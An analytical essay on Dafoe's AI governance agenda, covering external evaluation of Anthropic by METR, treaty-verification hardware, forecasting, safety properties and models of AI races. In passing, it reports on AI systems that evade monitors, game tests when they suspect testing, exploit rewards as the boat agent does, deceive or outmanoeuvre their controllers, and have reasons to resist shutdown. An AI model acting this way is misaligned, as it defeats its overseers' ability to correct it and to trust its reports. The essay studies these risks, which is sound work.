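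It may not be possible to do one well without the other. Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI systems, says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that for many risks, a company's rules, safeguards and working habits matter as much as the model does. One example it gives is whether a company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. An evaluator who finds that a model sometimes evades its monitors still has to ask who would notice and what they would do.

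Critics of the arrangement also raise both institutional and technical points. SE Gyges argues that METR is no real check because it is too close to Anthropic, it has too few staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests matter as well as their access, according to EconoTimes.

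#### A device for checking a treaty

Suppose two countries agree not to train AI models above a certain size. Each will want to check what the other's data centres are doing, but neither wants to reveal its commercial and military secrets. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device for this. It sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of all the data that passes through. If anyone alters the data, the fingerprint no longer matches, but nobody can reconstruct the data from the fingerprint.

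The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator stores the original data. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to them. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspectors check *k* records, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 3,200 checks, they have a 96% chance of detecting an operator who has falsified one record in a thousand. The device also removes hidden signals, such as messages encoded in the timing of the traffic. An operator could still run a forbidden computation, but would find it very hard to send the results out through the cables without leaving a record.

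The project is highly technical, but it isn't alignment research, because the device would work the same way whether or not the models in the data centre were aligned. Cankaya and colleagues leave the question of which computations to allow to regulators, and describe AI verification as a research agenda "spanning both technical and governance aspects". *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of such tools, similarly divides what an international agreement needs into rules, an institution to enforce them, and technical mechanisms to check compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) uses the word "governance" for the hardware itself, and concludes that the mechanisms most needed for verifying treaties are still at the research stage.

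The agenda contains evidence both for and against classifying verification tools as governance. Dafoe includes the technical verification of some properties of AI systems in a list of governance arrangements, but when he calls for "technical and governance research" on agreements, he seems to treat making such tools as something other than governance research. Under the definition of AI safety in note 56, a verification tool probably belongs to governance, because it is part of what he calls the context in which people build AI rather than part of building a safe AI system.

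#### Protecting whistleblowers

Dafoe also lists incentives and protections for whistleblowers among the governance arrangements that he says could depend on the character of the safety problem. An engineer who learns that a laboratory has skipped a safety test may keep quiet for fear of losing the job. If outsiders could easily see whether a system was safe, society would rely less on insiders to speak up. The protection would be a law, a contract or a company rule, and it counts as governance under all three readings.

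| Work | Inclusive reading | Two-field reading | Input reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training by Kutasov and colleagues | Governance | Safety | Safety, with findings that governance researchers can use |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Governance | Divided: assessing a model's alignment is safety, checking commitments is governance | A governance arrangement that relies on technical findings |
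| Treaty device by Cankaya and colleagues | Governance | Probably governance, though the work is technical | Governance, or a technical input to it |
| Whistleblower protection, from Dafoe's list | Governance | Governance | Governance |

The inclusive reading puts everything in the same category, so it is little help in deciding what kind of researcher to hire. It directly conflicts with the other two readings only on alignment training. The two-field reading fits the METR evaluators least well, because it has to split a job that one person may do in a single morning. The input reading fits them better, since it can count the arrangement as governance and the test results as an input to it.

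Mixed cases like this count against "exclusive" as a description of how people work in 2026, but they don't make the inclusive reading correct. Some jobs combine law and medicine, but surgery is not a branch of law. Similarly, the treaty device shows that technical work can be part of governance without alignment research being part of it too.

### What the text best supports

The agenda best supports a combination of the two-field and input readings, in which alignment research belongs to a separate field but governance researchers need to find out facts about alignment. Both passages in which Dafoe directly compares safety with governance separate them. The evidence for including alignment research is less direct. It comes from where he placed a chapter and from a definition of the AI governance *problem* that is wider than his account of what the *field* does. The distinction between problem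 and field explains most of the apparent conflict, because misaligned AI can be part of what governance has to deal with even if people in another field work out how to align it.

It is fairly certain that Dafoe did not regard designing alignment methods as governance work. It is much less certain that he intended an exact division with no overlap, since that depends on one hedged sentence in a footnote. Others also gave substantial input on several portions of the agenda, and Dafoe said he would update it, so small differences in wording may not reflect a worked-out position. A sentence that gave governance researchers the task of aligning AI systems would outweigh this evidence, but the agenda has none. The closest is in the laboratory scenario, where Dafoe lists how to build advanced AI safely as something the world would not yet know, but does not say who should find out.

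## The technical landscape cluster and the place it gives to alignment

Dafoe compares the technical landscape cluster to the study of steel in building a city. The cluster takes up 19 of the agenda's 53 pages, and almost half of those are about AI safety.

The skills he asked for are mostly useful for making estimates. Besides expertise in AI, he listed economic modelling, statistics, the history of technology, ways of combining expert opinions, scenario planning, and neuroscience and evolution. Most members of a team with these skills could not build a safe system, though the team might be able to estimate roughly what one would cost.

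### Mapping what AI could do

Dafoe first asked whether progress might be rapid and broad. If most of the important abilities arrive together, there is little point in predicting which will come first, so the answer affects how much of the cluster's other work is worth doing.

He listed several ways this could happen. Many tasks may depend on one underlying ability, so that a single advance improves performance on all of them. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on examples, had already done this for image recognition, translation, speech recognition and games. Progress can also jump when developers remove a bottleneck. In a footnote, Dafoe modelled this with the function

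*f*(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) = min(*X*, *Y*, *Z*),

in which the scarcest input sets the overall level. Suppose computing power and data both stand at 100 but algorithms only at 10. The result is 10, and a discovery that raises algorithms to 100 increases it tenfold at once. Dafoe called the unused surplus of computing power and data an "overhang". One of his examples was the internet, with its huge stock of text waiting for a system that could learn from it. Developers have since trained large language models on much of that text, and of all the routes on his list, this is probably the best description of what followed.

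More dramatically, AI could become good at AI research, so that each generation speeds up work on the next. Whether this feedback becomes an "intelligence explosion" depends on how much each improvement adds to the one after it. If a gain of 1 leads to a further gain of *a*, then *a*², and so on, the total levels off when *a* is below 1 (at 2, if *a* is 0.5) and grows without limit when *a* stays above 1. Some feedback of this kind existed by late 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded from METR's estimates for Anthropic that AI's contribution had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. That is a large effect, but a faster pace does not by itself mean that *a* is above 1.

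Dafoe also mentioned a large increase in investment, and the gap between the computing power needed to train a system and the amount needed to run it. If training takes a vast amount and running takes little, the owner can put thousands of copies to work on the same machines as soon as training ends.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bostrom had argued that rapid, general progress was plausible. Robin Hanson, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, among others, had argued against it, and history supported their view, since technology usually advances gradually, unevenly and in many places at once. Dafoe did not try to settle the dispute, but it matters for safety because if abilities arrive one at a time, people can learn from the failures of weak systems before anyone builds a much stronger one.

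Dafoe wanted researchers to work out what kinds of AI might appear in the slower scenarios, and in what order. AI in 2018 was narrow, and a program could be far better than any human at one game and far worse at another. That description is now out of date, because a single language model can translate, write software and answer the sort of common-sense question that Dafoe gave as an example of what AI could not do. His treatment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across many domains, has held up better. He thought the concept was useful to the extent that general abilities arrive together, transform the world and come early. An AI system that excels at hacking or surveillance might transform the world first.

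He also wanted to know the strategic properties of each new ability. A technology is "defence-biased" if, for a given goal, attacking costs more than defending. If an attacker has to spend $5 million to get past $1 million of defences, several rival powers can coexist fairly safely. A "destruction-biased" technology makes it easy to destroy things of value but not necessarily to seize them. A first-mover advantage rewards whoever develops or uses an ability earliest, and in the extreme case it lets one actor dominate the world.

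Opinions on these properties were often rather speculative. According to Dafoe, the AI researcher Yann LeCun believed that narrow defensive systems would beat general AI because they were specialised. Dafoe pointed out that, by the same reasoning, narrow offensive systems would also beat general AI, so the argument does not particularly favour defence.

Most of this part of the cluster has little to do with alignment. For example, an AI system that finds weaknesses in another country's computer networks is a weapon even if it does exactly what its owner intends, and the owner's rivals will worry more about it if it works well.

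### Measuring and forecasting progress

The next part of the cluster is more quantitative. Dafoe named computing power, talent, data, insight and money as the likely inputs to AI progress. He wanted researchers to measure them separately for each important company and country, especially China, because he considered it pivotal and poorly understood.

The simplest way to forecast is to extend the trend in one input, but with the figures he cited, the forecast depends heavily on which input is used. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI had estimated that the computing power used to train leading AI systems was doubling every three and a half months, or growing about elevenfold a year. The research group AI Impacts had found that the computing power a dollar could buy was doubling only every three to five years, or growing at most about 26% a year. If both were right, most of the growth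 came from developers using more hardware rather than from cheaper hardware. A budget that grew elevenfold a year would go from $1 million to over $1 billion in three years, so nobody could safely extend that trend for long.

Dafoe hoped for models that would combine several inputs to predict, for instance, how long AI would take to surpass humans at a task, given its past performance. Experts at the time made occasional predictions and perhaps changed their minds afterward, but nobody measured how accurate the predictions had been. He wanted explicit theories that made many testable predictions. If the theories failed, he wrote, researchers would at least have "hard evidence of our ignorance".

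His own figures came from a survey of AI researchers. In the introduction, he wrote that experts saw about a 10% chance that within a decade AI could transform welfare, wealth or power to an extent comparable with the nuclear or even the industrial revolution, and about a 25% chance within two decades. According to a footnote, these were the median answers to a question about AI that is better than all humans at all tasks. AI could transform the world with far less ability than that, so the survey implies that the chance of transformative AI was, if anything, greater than he reported.

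He also warned readers not to treat the forecasts as especially reliable. Nobody knew whether the respondents were well calibrated, meaning whether things they called 10% likely happened about 10% of the time, and they were not experts in forecasting or in the overall development of AI. Dafoe added, informally, that more careful approaches gave a similar timeline. Forecasters still disagreed widely in 2026. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, while a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had a median date of 2050 for AGI, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

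Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts. In an appendix on forecasting, Dafoe recommended events specified clearly enough that a clairvoyant could say whether they will happen without asking what the question means. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ended its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" without defining it, and Lee objected that nobody would know how to score it. The 2050 panel's definition required AI to surpass the top 10% of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

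A good indicator should also be accurate. If *E* is the important event and *Y* is the indicator, Dafoe wanted *P*(*Y* | *E*) and *P*(not *Y* | not *E*) both to be close to 1. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI is close to doing independent research, and that AI systems would pass some benchmark 95% of the time if it is close and 5% of the time if it isn't. A pass then raises the probability from 10% to 68%. But if developers can game the benchmark, so that systems pass 30% of the time when AI isn't close, a pass raises it only to 26%. The score in the boat-racing game was a poor indicator of progress for much the same reason.

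### How AI systems go wrong

Dafoe begins the safety chapter by noting that people work hard to keep bridges standing, make car brakes reliable and stop nuclear bombs from going off by accident. He thinks it plausible that advanced AI will need a comparable effort.

Some accidents, like the one involving Microsoft's chatbot Tay, happen because the AI is "too dumb". Small, deliberate changes to an image can make a classifier misidentify it. A report for the US military described deep learning as weak on the "ilities", among them reliability, maintainability and accountability. Simple programs can also interact badly. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading produced 20,000 erroneous trades and suddenly cut the value of American financial markets by a trillion dollars. Automated safety mechanisms stopped the crash, since people could not react in time.

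Other accidents happen because the AI is "too clever", as with the boat agent. Dafoe also cites a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by varying them and keeping the best. Its designers wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular electrical signal, but the algorithm found a circuit that worked as a radio receiver and picked up signals from nearby computers. Dafoe expected more advanced systems to come to understand human motives, and so be able to persuade, deceive and perhaps outmanoeuvre the people who control them.

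Dafoe compares this with the familiar economic problem of designing laws and regulations so that firms pursuing profit produce things society values. Like the boat agent, a company that pollutes a river because pollution costs it nothing has a measure of success that leaves out something people care about. His examples include Enron's fraudulent accounts, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and Volkswagen's deception over emissions. These scandals happened even though the companies employed people with common sense and the regulators were about as intelligent as the people they regulated. A powerful AI system might lack common sense and be much more intelligent than its overseers.

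Comparing AI systems to companies makes the danger easier to understand, but the remedies differ. A regulator can rarely change a company's goals, so it uses fines, inspections and liability to change what the company gains or loses by pursuing them. The developers of an AI system can try to change what the system pursues by altering its objective or its training. Alignment researchers work on this, and company law has only loose counterparts, such as a charter that commits a firm to a social purpose.

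Dafoe then summarises five insights from early work on AI at or above human level. Two are theses from Bostrom's work: orthogonality, which implies that intelligence does not ensure good goals, and instrumental convergence, which implies that most goals make power useful. He adds that tests might not reveal a bad goal, because the system could be too complex for people to spot it or could understand the test well enough to game it. Tests are weaker evidence when models can suspect they are being tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

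He also points out that people find it hard to state their preferences formally, and that a powerful system given a faulty statement of them as its goal may fail in extreme ways, as in the story of Midas. Finally, any scheme for control or alignment could fail irreversibly in many ways, and nobody has thought of some of the most dangerous ones. This last point is hard to dispute but also hard to apply, since it doesn't show how many unknown failures remain. Still, it is a reason for governance researchers to want the power to stop a system after release, instead of trusting a list of known faults.

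These ideas came largely from reasoning about hypothetical systems. Dafoe presents them as established insights and does not discuss objections to them in the chapter. He does criticise the overall approach for concentrating on accidents, in which a particular system does something its designers did not want. He thought researchers had neglected "systemic" risks, which come from competition and cooperation among many agents. For example, AI could upset the balance between nuclear powers so quickly that they drift into war before developing the norms and institutions to prevent it. This could happen without anyone misusing an AI system or any system malfunctioning.

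Even perfect alignment would therefore not be enough. Two countries could each have military AI that carries out its government's wishes and still end up in a war that neither wanted. Systemic risk also blurs the boundary of the safety chapter. Dafoe says AI safety should reduce "emergent risks", but the remedies he mentions for the nuclear case are understandings, norms and institutions, which all belong to governance.

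### Six properties of a safe system

When Google's photo service labelled pictures of black people as gorillas, the company removed "gorilla" and similar categories from the service, which did not make the software any better at recognising people. Dafoe used this as an example of a patch that would not generalise. He wanted methods that would keep working as systems became more capable, and listed six properties one might aim for in such methods, drawing on a framework by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

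**Reliability and security** mean that a system behaves as its designers intend in a wide range of situations, including when someone attacks it. **Intelligibility** means that people can understand what the system has learned, for example by visualising the image features that different parts of a network respond to.

**Performance and safety guarantees** are more demanding. Researchers use formal verification to try to prove an upper limit on the probability of unsafe behaviour. The boat agent's designers would need to watch about 30,000 races without a collision to be 95% confident, from testing alone, that it would hit another boat in fewer than one race in 10,000. That result would hold only for conditions like those in the test, whereas a proof could cover every condition its assumptions allow.

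**Corrigibility** means that the system lets people correct it. An agent that earns points by racing has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it will earn nothing afterwards. One approach adjusts the rewards to make the agent indifferent to interruption. Another makes the agent uncertain about the true reward. If the boat agent treated its score as only evidence of what the designers wanted, it could take an attempt to switch it off as a sign that it had misinterpreted that evidence.

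Limiting an AI system's capabilities is a cruder kind of protection. Developers might isolate the system from the outside world, build an "oracle" that only answers questions, or provide a set of specialised services instead of one general agent.

Dafoe describes **value specification** as related to alignment. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain a person's behaviour. Someone who always steers round the other boats, even when this is slower, presumably cares about not hitting them, although no score rewards this. Other methods learn from people's judgements about which of two outcomes is better, or penalise a system for large side effects.

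Technical alignment in the narrow sense is only one of six topics in this list. It is more important than that count suggests, because corrigibility and limits on capability matter most when alignment may have failed. Dafoe's questions for governance researchers come in the next part of the chapter and are about costs, incentives and verification.

### What safety costs

The agenda lists more inputs to the safety production function than Dafoe's slides at NIPS did. The additions include limits on the speed, generality or capability of the finished system, and on the devices through which it acts. A developer who relies on these limits gets more safety by accepting worse performance, which is the safety-performance trade-off.

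How much the trade-off matters depends on what performance is worth. Economists measure this with elasticity, roughly the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. Suppose that safety limits make an AI system 5% less capable and that its developer has $1 billion in revenue. If the elasticity of revenue with respect to capability is 0.5, the developer loses about 2.5%, or $25 million. If the elasticity is 4, the developer loses about 19%, or $190 million. The loss could be far greater if customers cared only about which system was best, because even a slightly weaker system would lose most of them, which is one reason developers might race.

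Dafoe thought safe AI would probably be manageable if the trade-off was modest and the returns to performance were fairly inelastic. If the trade-off was steep, or the returns were highly elastic, he expected a much harder governance problem that might need "more extreme solutions". The expected penalty for breaking a rule has to outweigh what a developer can gain by breaking it. If an authority catches every violation, a fine of $30 million is enough when compliance costs $25 million, but far too small when compliance costs $190 million. If the authority catches only one violation in five, the fine has to be more than $125 million when compliance costs $25 million, and more than $950 million when it costs $190 million. Few regulators could impose a fine that large on a firm with $1 billion in revenue, and the firm might move to another country first.

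The "or" in his argument is slightly too strong, because if safety did not reduce performance, the developer would have no reason to skip it, however valuable performance was. Progress in alignment can therefore also make governance easier. A method that achieves the same safety with a 1% loss of capability instead of 5% reduces the lost revenue in the expensive case from $190 million to about $40 million, which also lowers the fine needed to deter a violation.

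### A scale of difficulty

People already had views about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, but they rarely stated them precisely. Dafoe placed these views on a scale that measures the cost of safety as a percentage of the cost of the system. The cost could be in money, time or whatever else was most appropriate. The table applies the scale to a hypothetical system that costs $1 billion to develop.

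| View | Cost of safety | For a $1 billion system | What the work is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% to 10% | $10 million to $100 million | A modest effort reliably prevents catastrophe |
| Medium | 10% to 100% | $100 million to $1 billion | Making a nuclear power plant safe |
| Hard or near impossible | More than 100%, perhaps much more | More than $1 billion, and so more than $2 billion in total | Landing on the moon without ever having done a test launch |

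Dafoe also listed "We don't know" as a view. He divided the medium view into four cases, which share the same range of costs and differ mainly in whether developers have an incentive to pay. Suppose that safety for the $1 billion system costs $300 million and reduces the chance of a disaster from 20% to 1%.

In the easiest case, incentives are already aligned. Companies do not want their bridges to fall down, because they bear much of the cost. If a disaster would cost the developer $2 billion, the safety work saves it an average of 19% of that, or $380 million, so it will spend the $300 million the work costs without anyone telling it to.

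Incentives may also become aligned after some accidents. Suppose a disaster would cost the developer only $1 billion but would cost other people $20 billion. The safety work would then save the developer $190 million on average, which is less than the work costs, although it would save everyone together almost $4 billion. Smaller accidents might then lead to lawsuits and new regulations that make developers pay for a tenth of the harm they cause others. The developer would then have $3 billion at stake, and the safety work would save it $570 million on average.

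Dafoe notes that the case for relying on markets and courts for safety depends on recoverable accidents happening before an unrecoverable one. That is much less likely if progress is rapid and broad, since there may be no period in which systems are strong enough to cause a scandal but too weak to cause a catastrophe. The case therefore depends partly on the answer to the question about the speed of progress at the start of the cluster.

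In the "muddle through" case, incentives never become fully aligned, but people still reduce the risk enough, as they have so far with nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. The developer might give in to some pressure and spend $150 million, which reduces the chance of disaster to 5%. That is worse than 1%, but society may get by.

The most pessimistic case adds other problems to bad incentives, including overconfidence, misperception and disagreement about what safety requires. Dafoe thought this view most plausible if reckless development produced no warning accidents and if the safety production function was steep at medium levels of input. A compromise that provided half the money might then buy almost no safety. For example, $150 million might reduce the chance of disaster only from 20% to 18%. A developer that had never seen an accident might also put the chance of disaster at only 2%.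 Even with $3 billion at stake, it would then think the full programme worth no more than $60 million.

Regulation could move the developer from one of these cases to another, for instance by making it liable for harm to others. Alignment research could change the cost that all four cases share. If someone found a way to achieve the same safety for $50 million, the system would be in the easy category, and a developer with only $1 billion at stake would have good reason to use that method.

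A weakness of the scale is that Dafoe does not say whether the cost of safety includes the research behind the methods. Several developers might share a technique that took ten years to discover but costs each of them little to apply. Safety would then be easy for a single company deciding what to do next year, but it might be medium or hard for a government deciding how much research to fund.

Experience with current models does not settle where future ones belong on the scale. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. He illustrated the possible levels of difficulty with a graph of three probability distributions by Chris Olah, whom Dafoe had thanked in the agenda. A distribution expresses a view better than a single category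 does, because a person who gives medium a 60% chance and hard a 30% chance should prepare for both, and could easily forget the 30% when choosing from a list of categories.

### Can outsiders tell whether a system is safe?

Any rule or agreement that requires safety measures needs a way to check that developers have taken them. Dafoe asked whether the features that make an AI system safe would be visible to outsiders, as "non-intrusive" oversight would require. He wondered whether developers could separate a machine's objectives from its capabilities. Inspectors could then examine the objectives without learning many technical secrets, and people without technical training could debate whether they were acceptable. Today's language models don't have this separation, because training stores a model's capabilities and its tendencies in the same set of numbers.

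METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a fairly favourable test of his question, since the reviewers were experts and the company was cooperating. METR (2026) had already published one critical review in May. After seeing some non-public material, METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. This finding did not mean that the risk was high.

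METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) followed in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

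These findings only partly answer Dafoe's question. The reviewers could say something useful about risk, but much less about whether the models were aligned. They were reassured about risk because the models could not do enough damage, and that reason gets weaker as models become more capable. Even this limited review depended on access that outsiders do not normally have, since a reader with only the public version would have thought too highly of the monitoring.

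METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out in November. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions mattered to METR's findings. A company may accept such intrusive oversight from a non-profit it has chosen to work with, but a government would be much less likely to accept it from a rival's inspectors.

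Access may not be the main obstacle, however. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature, because AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Researchers also lack settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. When a company reports good scores on alignment benchmarks, outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has merely taught the model to do well on them. If Cotra is right, an inspector with complete access to a laboratory would still not know exactly what to measure, and finding out is largely a job for safety researchers.

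## The AI politics and ideal governance clusters

Dafoe's second cluster, AI politics, is largely about the pressures that might keep developers from waiting to learn whether an AI system is safe and acting on the answer, even if safety researchers had settled how to tell. The third, AI ideal governance, is about what people would build if they could cooperate well enough to escape those pressures. AI politics takes up 14 pages of the agenda and ideal governance only four. Neither has a chapter on alignment, but both discuss it as something that governments and firms can make easier or harder.

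### From domestic politics to international security

Dafoe began with domestic politics. He thought the character of a government depends partly on who controls wealth and partly on the technologies available for surveillance, repression, persuasion, advice and collective action. AI could change all of these, and not always in the same direction. Cheap surveillance would probably strengthen authoritarian governments, but it could also help countries check that others are keeping to an AI agreement. AI might also make it easier for voters to coordinate. In one of Dafoe's examples, an American promises to vote for a third-party candidate if 40% of the electorate agrees to do the same.

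Another of his examples shows that technical alignment can make a political problem worse. Dictators have usually needed officers and soldiers who are willing to use force against the public, and this need has been one of the checks on their power. Autonomous weapons could remove that check, and they would be more dangerous if they were well aligned in the narrow sense of reliably doing what the dictator intended.

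Public opinion can also push a government into a race. American intelligence agencies knew about Soviet progress before the satellite Sputnik launched, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade the public that the launch wasn't significant. The launch still reoriented American technology policy within months. Dafoe wanted researchers to anticipate similar moments for AI, although he thought domestic questions in general mattered less if very advanced AI arrived within ten years.

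Dafoe worried about concentration in the world economy. AI services are expensive to develop but cheap to supply, and a firm with more customers collects more data, which improves its product and attracts more customers. A few firms could end up with most of the profits. Other countries might then subsidise national champions, or compete to offer the firms the lowest taxes. Dafoe expected these questions to matter most as long as AI gave no strategic military advantage. If it did, he thought security concerns would probably dominate.

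He thought international security might be the most important part of the cluster. He saw autonomous weapons and AI-assisted hacking as milder versions of later problems, and thought solutions to them might be a foundation for solving those. He also asked when a government might "securitise" AI research, that is, treat it as a matter of national security and perhaps restrict what researchers can publish. If a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, the leader should arguably stop its methods from spreading. But secrecy can also make rivals more suspicious, so the advice depends on how such races work.

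### Caution and the pressure to hurry

Dafoe defines a technology race as a competition with large gains from relative advantage. Developers in a race have a strong reason to give up other things they value, such as safety or transparency, for a better chance of getting ahead.

He then conjectures that great caution before deploying powerful systems may be "close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for safety and alignment. This would mean that a sufficiently cautious developer almost always succeeds, while a careless one rarely ends up with an aligned system by luck.

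The claim that caution could be nearly sufficient is the more surprising half of the conjecture, because a laboratory can postpone a release for two years and still not know how to correct the system's goals. The conjecture makes more sense if cautious developers would use the time to find a method, or would keep postponing until somebody else found one. But even then, caution guarantees only that nobody deploys a misaligned system, and an aligned one might never appear. A sufficiently capable system might also do harm during testing. Dafoe presents the conjecture as a worry and doesn't argue for it, so it is better treated as a reason to study races than as a finding about alignment.

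If he is right, however, competition matters to alignment because, as he had said in Boston, a race can deprive developers of the time to be careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

Some heads of leading laboratories seem to accept that competition limits their caution. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

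### A model of racing

To support the link between racing and unsafe AI, Dafoe cites his Oxford colleagues' model of competing teams. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which it cannot change, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is

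*c* − *s*,

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Every bit of safety therefore slows a team down by the same amount. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The precautions of the losing teams make no difference, since they never finish.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A team values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

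The name "enmity" is slightly misleading, because enmity also depends on how bad the disaster would be. Suppose a country values winning at 10, a rival's success at 0 and a disaster at −90. On a scale where a disaster is 0 and winning is 1, the rival's success is worth 0.9, so enmity is only 0.1. The two countries may detest each other, but both fear the disaster far more than they fear the other's success.

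For example, suppose two teams, North and South, have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5. If both choose a safety level of 0.9, North wins with a score of −0.1 to South's −0.3, and the chance of disaster is 10%. If South then lowers its safety level to 0.6, its score rises to 0 and it wins despite being less capable, but the chance of disaster rises to 40%. South still prefers this because its expected value rises from 0.45 (half of 0.9) to 0.6.

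North can respond by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8, which puts it back in front. South can then cut to just under 0.6, and so on. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If the teams know each other's capabilities, they reach it when the leader's safety has fallen to

*s* = Δ/*e*,

where Δ is its lead in capability. For North this is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. To win from there, South would have to cut its safety below 0.2, and so would expect to get less than 0.2. It can get 0.2 (half of 0.4) by letting North win.

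So North wins in the end, as the most capable team does in every equilibrium that Armstrong and colleagues describe. South's temporary victory illustrates how the scoring works and is not a prediction that reckless outsiders will win. But the threat from South alone raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 60%, even though South never builds anything.

### Enmity, numbers and information

The formula for the leader's safety also shows why a small lead is dangerous. If North's lead were 0.4 instead of 0.2, North could keep its safety at 0.8. If its lead stayed at 0.2 but enmity were 1 instead of 0.5, North would have to lower its safety to 0.2.

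For the general case, Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is large, skill matters a lot and a team gains relatively little by skimping on safety. They then compare three situations that differ in what the teams know.

In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all teams choose the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If this is more than 1, the teams choose total safety.

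If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks. If all capabilities are public, the size of the lead determines *s*, as it did for North and South. The table gives the chance of disaster for a few cases.

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
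|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Having fewer teams usually does too, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With *μ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% for two teams but 4.0% for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to come first among five.

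Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that ignorance is safest, because a team that doesn't know it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has less reason to cut corners. They thought AI developers in 2013 were in roughly this position, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. They suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. They were less sure about keeping capabilities secret, because secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

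### What later models change

The race is very simple. It happens once, the teams cannot negotiate, and the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, objected to the certainty. Research involves luck, so they made the chance that team 1 beats team 2

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)),

where *k* is capability minus safety, as before, and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. When South is at 0 and North at −0.1, South wins about 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 10 and 99% if *m* is 50.

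They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. When capabilities are published, rivals may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. The first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive, so the warning about too much information holds only for those races. This matters because most agreements require rivals to reveal something about their capabilities.

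Dafoe had asked whether races are more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, and the answer is also less clear than the example of North and South suggests. He cited an economic model in which competition is most intense when the rivals are far apart. He returned to the question with Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), which models when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. In their model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, this line of work found that a wider gap reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high.

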